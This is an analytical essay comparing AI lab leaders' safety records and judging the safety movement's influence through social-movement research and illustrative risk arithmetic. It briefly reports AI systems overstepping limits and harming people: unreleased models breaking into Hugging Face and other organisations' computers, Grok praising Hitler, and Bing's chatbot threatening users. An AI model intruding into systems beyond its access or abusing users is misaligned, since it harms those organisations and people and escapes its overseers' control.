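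Altman's most expensive choice was to take no direct stake in OpenAI. Brockman's shares are worth almost $30 billion, and Altman could presumably have had at least as many. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that he also gave the nonprofit $3.75 million and passed "a multiple of that" in equity interests to early employees. This is good evidence that he didn't build OpenAI to get rich from its shares, but much weaker evidence of a commitment to safety, since he could want power or a place in history.

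Altman has financial conflicts too. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has a stake: Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman also told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but confirmed at the 2026 trial that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. The omission was probably worth little money to him, but it resembles the behavior described by colleagues who testified that he told them things that were incomplete or untrue.

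The Pentagon deal raises questions about both Altman's honesty and his judgment. He said he was trying to calm the dispute, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. Yet he could have helped Anthropic more by waiting a week, because the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace Claude. Amodei accused him of deliberately undercutting public support for Anthropic, but no public evidence shows what Altman intended. Altman conceded in a memo that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

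A leader can fear AI sincerely and still behave this way. In private emails from 2015, Altman proposed requiring board approval for any dangerous release, which makes it hard to believe he invented his concern for the public. The doubts are mainly about whether others can trust what he says, and whether he would keep to a precaution once it became expensive. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got far less computing power than it was promised, which suggests that he might not.

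### Dario Amodei

Amodei has described the danger in specific terms for years and has said he would prefer to go slower. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he agreed with Hassabis that a slower pace "would be better for the world", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, his usual reason for not slowing down alone.

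The refusal in February is the best-documented costly choice by any of the five men. It put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). That was only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, then running at $19 billion. The threatened label was the larger risk, because about 80% of the revenue came from businesses, and nobody yet knew how many of them would have to stop using Claude.

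Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store, and many OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The refusal therefore looks like less of a sacrifice in hindsight, but Amodei should be judged on what he expected beforehand. He probably foresaw some goodwill from staff and recruits, but he could hardly have counted on it to outweigh a fight with the government. Some of his investors were also frustrated with how he negotiated, according to The Decoder. Once the public had taken his side, backing down would have been damaging too, so his persistence after February is weaker evidence than the refusal itself.

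The refusal is less clear evidence of how Amodei would handle catastrophic risk. He gave up revenue over surveillance and weapons, which concern how customers use a finished model. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Amodei may be much less firm about whether to build the technology than about how people use it.

Anthropic did delay a model once. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT and took most of the consumer market. Anthropic was then a small research company with little to sell, so waiting may have been easier than it would be now. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed strategy with Amodei that autumn, came away thinking Anthropic would release only models a step behind the best. In March 2024 Anthropic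 launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than competitors' models. The company never published a promise to stay behind, so Amodei may have described an intention he later gave up. People who supported Anthropic because of that intention still had reason to feel misled.

Anthropic also gave up revenue when it stopped selling to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei puts the loss at several hundred million dollars. But he changed course over money from the Gulf. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment there, although doing so would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". His reason was that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. He was candid with his staff about the compromise,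 but anyone who accepts that reason could use it to justify almost any later compromise.

Amodei's memo about the Pentagon is less flattering to him. In the 1,600-word memo, sent to more than 2,000 employees, he called OpenAI's announcement "mendacious" and its staff "sort of a gullible bunch", and wrote that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". He attributed the government's hostility partly to Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise". Judge Lin's ruling supports his view that the government retaliated, but for Anthropic's criticism rather than its lack of donations. The memo leaked on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

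He didn't retract the particular claims, and he apologized while trying to negotiate with the people he had insulted. So the memo may be a better guide to his opinions than the apology. The memo is reassuring on one point, because the reasons he gave his staff for refusing the Pentagon's terms match the ones he gave the public.

On 26 February he wrote in a public statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court's opinion mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation then under way overseas. It is unclear who raised the question, or whether they raised it before his statement.

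### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis has asked for collective restraint more clearly than most of his competitors. At Davos he answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that regulates Wall Street brokers under government supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body could later coordinate a slowdown if it found serious dangers. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

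*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the proposal, collects the replies. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models were dangerous but none for what to do next. Others pointed out that a review before release would miss models that a lab uses only internally. They were proved right a week after Hassabis published his plan, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

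His choices are harder to compare with his words, because he doesn't control Google. The strongest evidence in his favour is the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders demanded when they sold the company in 2014. In 2018 he also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That year, after employees protested, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. It then published AI principles that ruled out some applications, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

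Google removed the list in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and democracies could no longer assume that their values would win. This is a respectable reason to change one's mind, but Hassabis went on to say that "nothing's changed about our principles", since the principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until he resigned over the issue, replied that a rule against weapons is different from a promise to weigh benefits against harms. He is right, and Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed is the clearest case of him describing his own conduct inaccurately.

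In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's. They state that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told reporters that this wording isn't binding. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google also has to adjust its safety filters at the government's request and has no right to veto a lawful operation.

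Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how it uses the models, so Hassabis can't be sure he is keeping his 2018 pledge, though the deal doesn't prove he has broken it. Google has sometimes turned down military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build autonomous drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

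Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says they never did. Readers can't check much of Turner's account because he doesn't quote private remarks without permission, and he doesn't know what Hassabis said to Pichai. The episode is evidence of Hassabis's weakness if Pichai overruled him, but if Hassabis agreed with the deal, his values have changed since 2014. In either case, Hassabis had given up on formal safeguards and decided to rely on trust within Google, as Turner's fellow employee Andreas Kirsch points out. The Pentagon deal was a serious test of that decision, and it went badly for anyone who had relied on the original ban.

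### Elon Musk

Musk warned the public about AI before he had an AI company. In 2014 he called it "our biggest existential threat", and in 2017 he urged American governors to regulate it before a disaster forced them to. He has since put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10–20%. His early gifts to the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI were small for someone so rich, but few people were giving anything to the cause in 2015.

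In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter, which asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had founded xAI thirteen days earlier. A six-month pause would have ended that September, and xAI didn't launch its first model, Grok, until November, so the pause would have held back his competitors while he hired staff and bought chips. An insincere founder would have been at least as eager to sign as a sincere one, so his signature isn't evidence that he was sincere.

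Musk didn't announce xAI until July. He then said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would build it in a good way. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same argument before him. His own theory of safety was that a "maximally curious" AI would preserve humanity because people are more interesting than empty planets. Few safety researchers found this convincing, since a curious scientist may also experiment on whatever interests him.

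xAI's record is the worst of the labs that claim to worry about catastrophe. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one that August. In July its chatbot praised Hitler on X, for which the company apologised and blamed a faulty update. Days later it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which drew unusually public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop Grok from creating sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as Transformer reported. None of these failures was close to a catastrophe, but all were easier to prevent than one.

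Former employees told *The Verge* in early 2026 that safety hardly existed as a function at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, not that of a department that exists to reassure outsiders. This leaves no one in particular at xAI accountable for safety failures, though the approach might be reasonable at a company with good results.

Musk's support for California's SB 1047, which would have bound xAI, is the best evidence on the other side. He gave up little by supporting it, since he only had to post a message and the bill would have bound OpenAI too. He did not oppose the Pentagon's terms, which xAI accepted before OpenAI did.

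### Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg has expressed the least concern about AI risk of these leaders, so his conduct conflicts least with what he has said. In 2017 he called people who predicted AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and he did not sign the extinction statement in 2023. In January 2024 he announced that Meta would build general intelligence, and in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would give everyone a personal version. By then Meta had spent $14.3 billion on nearly half of Scale AI, a data company, largely to recruit its founder to lead the effort.

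His one notable change of position is on openness. In July 2024 he argued that publishing models for anyone to download made the world safer, because more people could inspect them and no single company would control the technology. He also admitted that doing so suited Meta, which didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He may have begun to take the danger more seriously as the models improved. Meta had also started spending far more on them, which gave it a commercial reason not to publish them.

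Zuckerberg is not known to have given up money or speed because of catastrophic risk. Meta said in its February 2025 safety framework that it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce, but it has never announced such a stop. Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown that the other four leaders endorsed in September 2026, arguing that each lab already has enough reason to be careful.

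That reason may not be strong enough. A lab would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, so it has less incentive than the public to prevent one. Employees' messages that New Mexico filed in a child safety lawsuit give one indication of how he weighs smaller harms. According to Reuters, employees wrote that he had decided against letting parents switch off Meta's chatbots for teenagers. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents.

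Zuckerberg has one advantage over his competitors in honesty, because he has never claimed to fear extinction from AI and so can't be accused of ignoring his own warnings. But if the danger is real, his consistency isn't reassuring, since a leader who sees no danger won't look for it.

### Comparing unequal records

| Leader | Strongest evidence of concern for safety | Strongest evidence against | What remains unknown |
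|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman** | Proposed a board veto on dangerous releases in a private email in 2015 | OpenAI's safety team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised; colleagues testified that he misled them | Whether he would delay a valuable model if nobody made him |
| **Amodei** | Refused the Pentagon's terms despite threats to the whole business | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while pursuing self-improving AI | Whether he would ever stop training a model at great cost |
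| **Hassabis** | Made a military ban and an ethics board conditions of selling DeepMind | Helped to remove Google's ban on weapons work, then denied that its principles had changed | What he argued for inside Google, and whether Pichai overruled him |
| **Musk** | Warned of the danger and funded safety work before he had a lab to promote; backed SB 1047 | xAI's repeated failures at basic precautions | How xAI decides that a model is safe to release |
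| **Zuckerberg** | Meta's written commitment to stop developing a model with critical risks | Opposed a coordinated slowdown and spent heavily against state regulation | Whether he has seriously examined the case for catastrophic risk |

The row on Altman rests on far more evidence than the others. His colleagues have testified about him under oath, and Musk's lawsuit made public a decade of OpenAI's emails, text messages and private notes. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyers used the same material against Musk. But those messages are mostly about who would control OpenAI and contain little about how Musk has run xAI.

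No court case has examined the other labs' files for what their leaders say in private about catastrophic risk. The public has seen a few leaked messages from Amodei and one former employee's account of Hassabis. Lawsuits against Meta have produced many internal documents, but those documents concern children and social media. Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon were about the government's motives, so they revealed less about Amodei than Musk's suit did about Altman.

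The absence of a scandal is informative only if a scandal would probably have come out. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawsuit like Musk's would expose a serious deception 80% of the time, that ordinary reporting would expose one 10% of the time, and that neither ever produces a false finding. If a lawsuit finds nothing, the odds that the leader is honest rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If reporters find nothing, the odds rise by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. The scrutiny of Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg on this subject has been close to ordinary reporting, so the fact that little has been found against them should barely change anyone's opinion of their honesty.

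Exposure can also help a leader. Altman's proposal for a board veto became public only because of the lawsuit, and Hassabis may have written equally creditable messages that nobody outside Google has read. The missing evidence from the other labs could therefore help or hurt their leaders' reputations. Amodei had to apologise within a day of one memo reaching the press, and few chief executives would look good if a hostile lawyer could choose from ten years of their messages.

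## How to judge whether safety advocacy succeeded

To judge whether the people who lobbied, funded and worked for lab leaders made AI any safer, one has to decide what counts as success and then estimate how much of it would have happened without those advocates. The leaders' private files wouldn't show this, even if all of them became public.

### Four measures of success

Activity is the easiest thing to measure, including money spent, bills introduced and letters signed, such as the 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. Adopted rules are nearly as easy to count, and include California's SB 53 and the safety frameworks that 12 companies had by the end of 2025. Changed decisions are harder to establish, because that requires showing that someone at a lab did something she would not otherwise have done, such as delay a model. Advocates ultimately care about making a catastrophe less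 likely, but nobody can observe that reduction in risk directly.

The political scientist Paul Schumaker drew up a similar scale for protest movements. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) lists its levels as access, agenda, policy, output and impact. Officials may listen to a movement, debate its issue, pass a law and enforce it without reducing the problem.

A campaign can therefore do well on activity and rules and still fail to reduce risk. For example, campaigners might persuade every lab to publish a safety framework, but each lab might set its thresholds just above what its next model can do. The frameworks would change no decisions, but legislators might conclude that the industry is already managing the risk and drop a stricter bill. The world would then be more dangerous than if there had been no campaign, even though the campaigners got every rule they asked for.

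Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a modest law often convinces politicians that they have dealt with a problem and exhausts the campaigners who wanted more. After California passed SB 53, New York's governor had the stronger RAISE Act rewritten to resemble it. SB 53 may have kept New York from getting a better law, although the governor might have weakened the bill anyway.

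Advocates can also reduce risk in ways that barely affect the other measures. For example, a safety researcher might privately talk an executive out of a reckless test, and nobody outside the company would know to count it.

### Gamson's test: recognition against real gains

The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). He also asked whether the people the group fought for gained anything new. The two answers give four possible outcomes.

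| | **New gains** | **No new gains** |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents don't accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation is a particular danger for the safety movement because labs can easily offer it jobs, board seats and respectful meetings. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board looks like an example. The funder gained the seat in 2017, but OpenAI still created a for-profit company two years later. However, Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, later used her own seat on the board to help dismiss Altman, so board seats did give people from the movement some power.

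The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring came closer to preemption. Several of the final terms met the campaigners' objections, while OpenAI was subpoenaing groups that had criticised the plan. Protesters who want a ban on recursive self-improvement have won neither the ban nor recognition from the labs, but it is too early to call that a collapse.

Gamson's test is harder to apply to AI safety than to the trade unions that made up much of his sample. Union members can count their wages, but the main gain from AI safety would be a disaster that doesn't happen. One has to check instead whether the movement's demands were met, and the result depends on which demand one picks. Several labs gave a full response to advocates who asked them to publish safety frameworks. But advocates who wanted a lab to stop training whenever it couldn't show that a model was safe have so far gained little beyond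 a hearing, which is co-optation in Gamson's terms.

Gamson found that groups with a single demand, central organisation and no factions succeeded more often. If he is right, the safety movement should do badly, since its members disagree about whether to work for the labs or shut them down. But another sociologist, Jack Goldstone, reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference. In his account, groups succeeded when the whole country was in crisis.

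Goldstone's explanation fits AI rather well. The Senate asked Altman about regulation after ChatGPT startled the public, and the White House got the labs to sign an accord after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Two examples picked in hindsight can't prove the explanation, and advocates can still have proposals ready for when a frightened government needs them. But advocates deserve less credit for the timing than a list of their campaigns would suggest.

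### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

A safety framework is a form of self-regulation, which researchers have studied in industries whose harm is easier to measure. According to Nash, trade associations tend to adopt self-regulatory codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. America's chemical companies were in that position after a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

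The chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled no company for falling short by the time King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

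King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how poisonous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, so they could tell whether a company was dirtier or cleaner than its peers and how that changed from year to year.

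Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But the adjusted comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or quit after 1990, so it was a weak test. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster, and did not prove that it made any of them worse.

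Yet the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster than members after 1990, so the fall can't simply be credited to Responsible Care. Without that comparison, an observer who knew that every member had adopted the codes and that emissions had nearly halved would have judged the programme a great success. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it, which would be a real benefit, though not the advertised one.

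Their study measured toxic emissions but not accidents or worker safety, and members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported more carefully. Still, there are good reasons to expect a code without penalties to disappoint. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three of them: companies with poor records join to avoid scrutiny, members stop trying once they have joined, and outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified similar problems in Responsible Care and concluded that self-regulation needed a better system around it.

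Nuclear power is the encouraging counterexample. American nuclear operators set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in a detailed history. King and Lenox point out that the institute had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little competition.

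Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut a lab down for ignoring its own safety framework. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. The evaluators embedded in the labs are a step towards third-party checking.

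King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because the law made every plant report its emissions. No lab has to report a comparable figure for catastrophic risk. Researchers' scores for safety frameworks mostly measure what companies have written down, much as a count of Responsible Care's management practices would have.

### Luck, credit and lasting change

Advocacy is also hard to judge because similar campaigns can have very different results. Teles and Schmitt compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had large budgets, years of preparation and support from some businesses. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt write that the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". The campaign for SB 1047 failed because one governor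 vetoed the bill, and people would now be studying that campaign as a model if he had signed it.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to wait as long as they can before judging a victory, because politics continues after a law passes. US airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, but Congress gradually undid its 1986 tax reform. Anthropic's promise to pause training lasted less than two and a half years. An early success may also provoke opponents, as when a super PAC funded by the AI industry made the RAISE Act's author its first target.

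They also advise funders to judge their grants as a portfolio rather than one by one, since most advocacy fails and a few successes can make up for the failures. This makes sense for lobbying, where a failed campaign usually wastes only its budget. It works less well when the portfolio includes an AI lab. A funder who helps start a lab could speed up the whole industry, and the damage might outweigh the good from everything else the funder did.

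### Did safety advocates cause OpenAI's founding?

OpenAI was founded only once, so nobody can compare it with a control group, as King and Lenox did with chemical companies. Political scientists study single events through process tracing, which means looking for evidence that would be likely if a causal claim were true and unlikely if it were false. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence by how strongly it can support the claim.

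A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive. If a detective suspects someone of a murder in London, the suspect must have been in London that night. An alibi would clear him, but being there doesn't prove his guilt, since millions of other people were there too. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as witnesses finding the suspect holding a gun he has just fired, nearly proves the claim. Its absence weakens the claim only slightly, because murderers usually get rid of the gun. Evidence that could settle a case either way is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who evaluate programmes.

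If safety advocates caused OpenAI's founding, its founders must have known the advocates' arguments before they planned the lab. Musk and Altman did know them, since both had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by February 2015. The arguments should also appear in the founders' private plans and not only in their publicity, and they do appear in Altman's emails to Musk that year. If the two men had written only about salaries and market share, there would be strong reason to doubt that advocates caused the founding.

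A smoking gun would be a message from 2015 in which Musk or Altman wrote that he would never have started a lab if Bostrom or Yudkowsky hadn't frightened him. No such message is public. The nearest thing is Altman's remark that someone other than Google should build AI first, but ambition and a dislike of Google could also explain that. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, so the lack of such a message counts against the claim, but only slightly. The lawyers were looking for evidence about control and money, and neither side needed to prove where the founders' fears came from.

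The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google. Sherry Zaks, whose work Collier recommends in a note added in 2019, showed that rival explanations can both be true. Here they overlap a good deal, since Musk feared Google's lead partly because he thought AI was dangerous. Evidence of rivalry is therefore also some evidence of concern about safety. Hassabis, who was building AI himself, had also warned Musk about its dangers around 2012, so Musk's fear didn't come only from advocates.

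Safety advocates very probably influenced the decision to start OpenAI, and probably had even more influence on the choice to make it a nonprofit. But someone might still have founded a similar lab without them. Wealthy people had other reasons to want a competitor to Google, and a different pitch might have persuaded them a year or two later.

### Four verdicts on the movement

Many people outside the movement think its advocacy sped up the race. The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI contains some of their best evidence. Hao concludes that no company in Silicon Valley or China other than OpenAI was willing to spend without limit on larger language models until ChatGPT appeared. Dario Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips when a few dozen was considered a lot. Google had invented the underlying design, but its leaders didn't accept their research chief's proposal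 to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

Safety researchers also contributed to the technology. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. They wanted to teach machines what humans value, but the method also made chatbots much easier to sell.

The best reply is that Google already had the design, the data, the chips and a research chief who wanted to use them, so someone would probably have built something like ChatGPT within a few years. A later start might also have produced a more sudden jump, because cheaper chips could have made the first serious attempt much larger. These points make the harm from the acceleration uncertain, but they don't rule it out. A few more years would have been valuable if researchers and governments had used them well.

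Leaders such as Amodei judge safety advocacy more favorably, arguing that powerful AI was coming anyway and is safer because careful people are building it. They can point out that Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework and that other labs followed. Meta, whose leader had little to do with the movement, published one only in 2025, after governments had asked for it.

Critics answer that leaders who worried about safety at the start have not reliably acted carefully later. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety team too few chips, and Musk, an early donor to safety research, founded the lab with the worst record on basic precautions. Any company would also have adopted some of these practices for commercial reasons. Microsoft, for example, quickly limited its Bing chatbot in 2023 after the chatbot threatened and pestered users. So the movement can take credit only for the precautions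 that customers and regulators would not have demanded.

The Center for AI Safety and its allies accuse Anthropic of weakening its pledges, and many critics conclude that the movement won rules that companies weaken under pressure. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni 2008) describes a similar, older theory by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, in which governments make concessions to quiet a protest and withdraw them once it dies down. Giugni adds that attempts to test the theory on American welfare policy gave no clear answer.

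Anthropic's case differs from the theory because the company dropped its promise to pause while public concern was growing. Commercial pressure therefore explains the change better than public indifference does. The most hopeful reply is that some voluntary rules have been strengthened. California made safety frameworks a legal duty, and King says a federal report credited research he did with Lenox for helping Responsible Care improve. The verdict is a fair judgment of the voluntary promises, but it is too early to apply it to the laws.

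Loi and colleagues hold that the movement has distracted people from harms that AI already causes. They add that it may have misjudged even the long-term dangers. Human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can't cooperate against any major threat, but this is hard to quantify, so people who rank risks by calculation tend to overlook it. They also cite the movement's access to power. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

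The placement is good evidence of activity and access, but it doesn't show that the senator neglected discrimination or working conditions as a result. Campos and Schiff offer some evidence against the charge. They write that the AI ethics movement, which focuses on such harms, has been unusually successful at getting governments' attention, and that official AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethics. The charge about money is also uncertain, because donors who care most about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention rather than to groups like AlgorithmWatch. The objection about overlooked political dangers is harder to answer.

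Several of these verdicts could be true at once. Advocates could have sped up AI, made some labs more careful and won only weak rules. Judging whether the movement did more good than harm means weighing the extra speed against the extra care, and the result depends heavily on which labs would have existed without it.

### A worked example: adding one careful lab

To take an example with invented figures, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and advocates help to start one more lab. This makes every lab race harder, which adds one percentage point to the risk. The new lab has better safety practices, which would cut the risk by one point if it led the field. It has a 30% chance of leading, so on average its practices cut the risk by 0.3 points. Overall, the advocates have raised the risk by 0.7 points.

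Now suppose the lab had an 80% chance of existing anyway, founded by people without those practices. The race would then probably have sped up no matter what the advocates did. They are responsible for only a fifth of the extra speed (0.2 points), but they still deserve credit for all the extra care. The same lab now makes the world 0.1 points safer.

If *q* is the chance that the lab would have existed anyway without the safety practices, the advocates' net effect on risk, in percentage points, is

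(1 − q) × 1 − 0.3

The result is zero when *q* is 70%. The advocates did good if *q* is higher and harm if it is lower, even though the lab behaves the same way in both cases.

The second calculation favors the advocates because it assumes that the other founders would have taken none of the same precautions. If those founders would instead have adopted practices half as effective, for commercial reasons, the advocates can claim only half of the 0.3 points in the 80% of cases where the lab exists anyway. Their average contribution then falls to 0.18 points, slightly less than the 0.2 points of harm.

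| **Without the advocates** | **Risk added by racing** | **Risk removed by safety practices** | **Net effect** |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab would not exist | 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.7 points worse |
| 80% chance of the lab, with none of the practices | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points better |
| 80% chance of the lab, with practices half as effective | 0.2 points | 0.18 points | 0.02 points worse |

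Someone who accepts Hao's history will probably choose a low *q* for OpenAI, and someone who agrees with Altman that nobody could have stopped AI will choose a high one. These two people could agree about everything OpenAI has done and still disagree about whether founding it was a mistake.

Anthropic is harder to defend. Its founders left OpenAI largely over safety and trust, and its first investors came mostly from the movement or close to it, so it is hard to believe that a similar company had an 80% chance of appearing without them. With the figures above and a *q* near zero, Anthropic could break even only if it was certain to lead, or if its rivals copied its precautions thoroughly enough to become just as safe. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying enough of them. If joining the race added less than a point of risk, Anthropic would have less to make up for.
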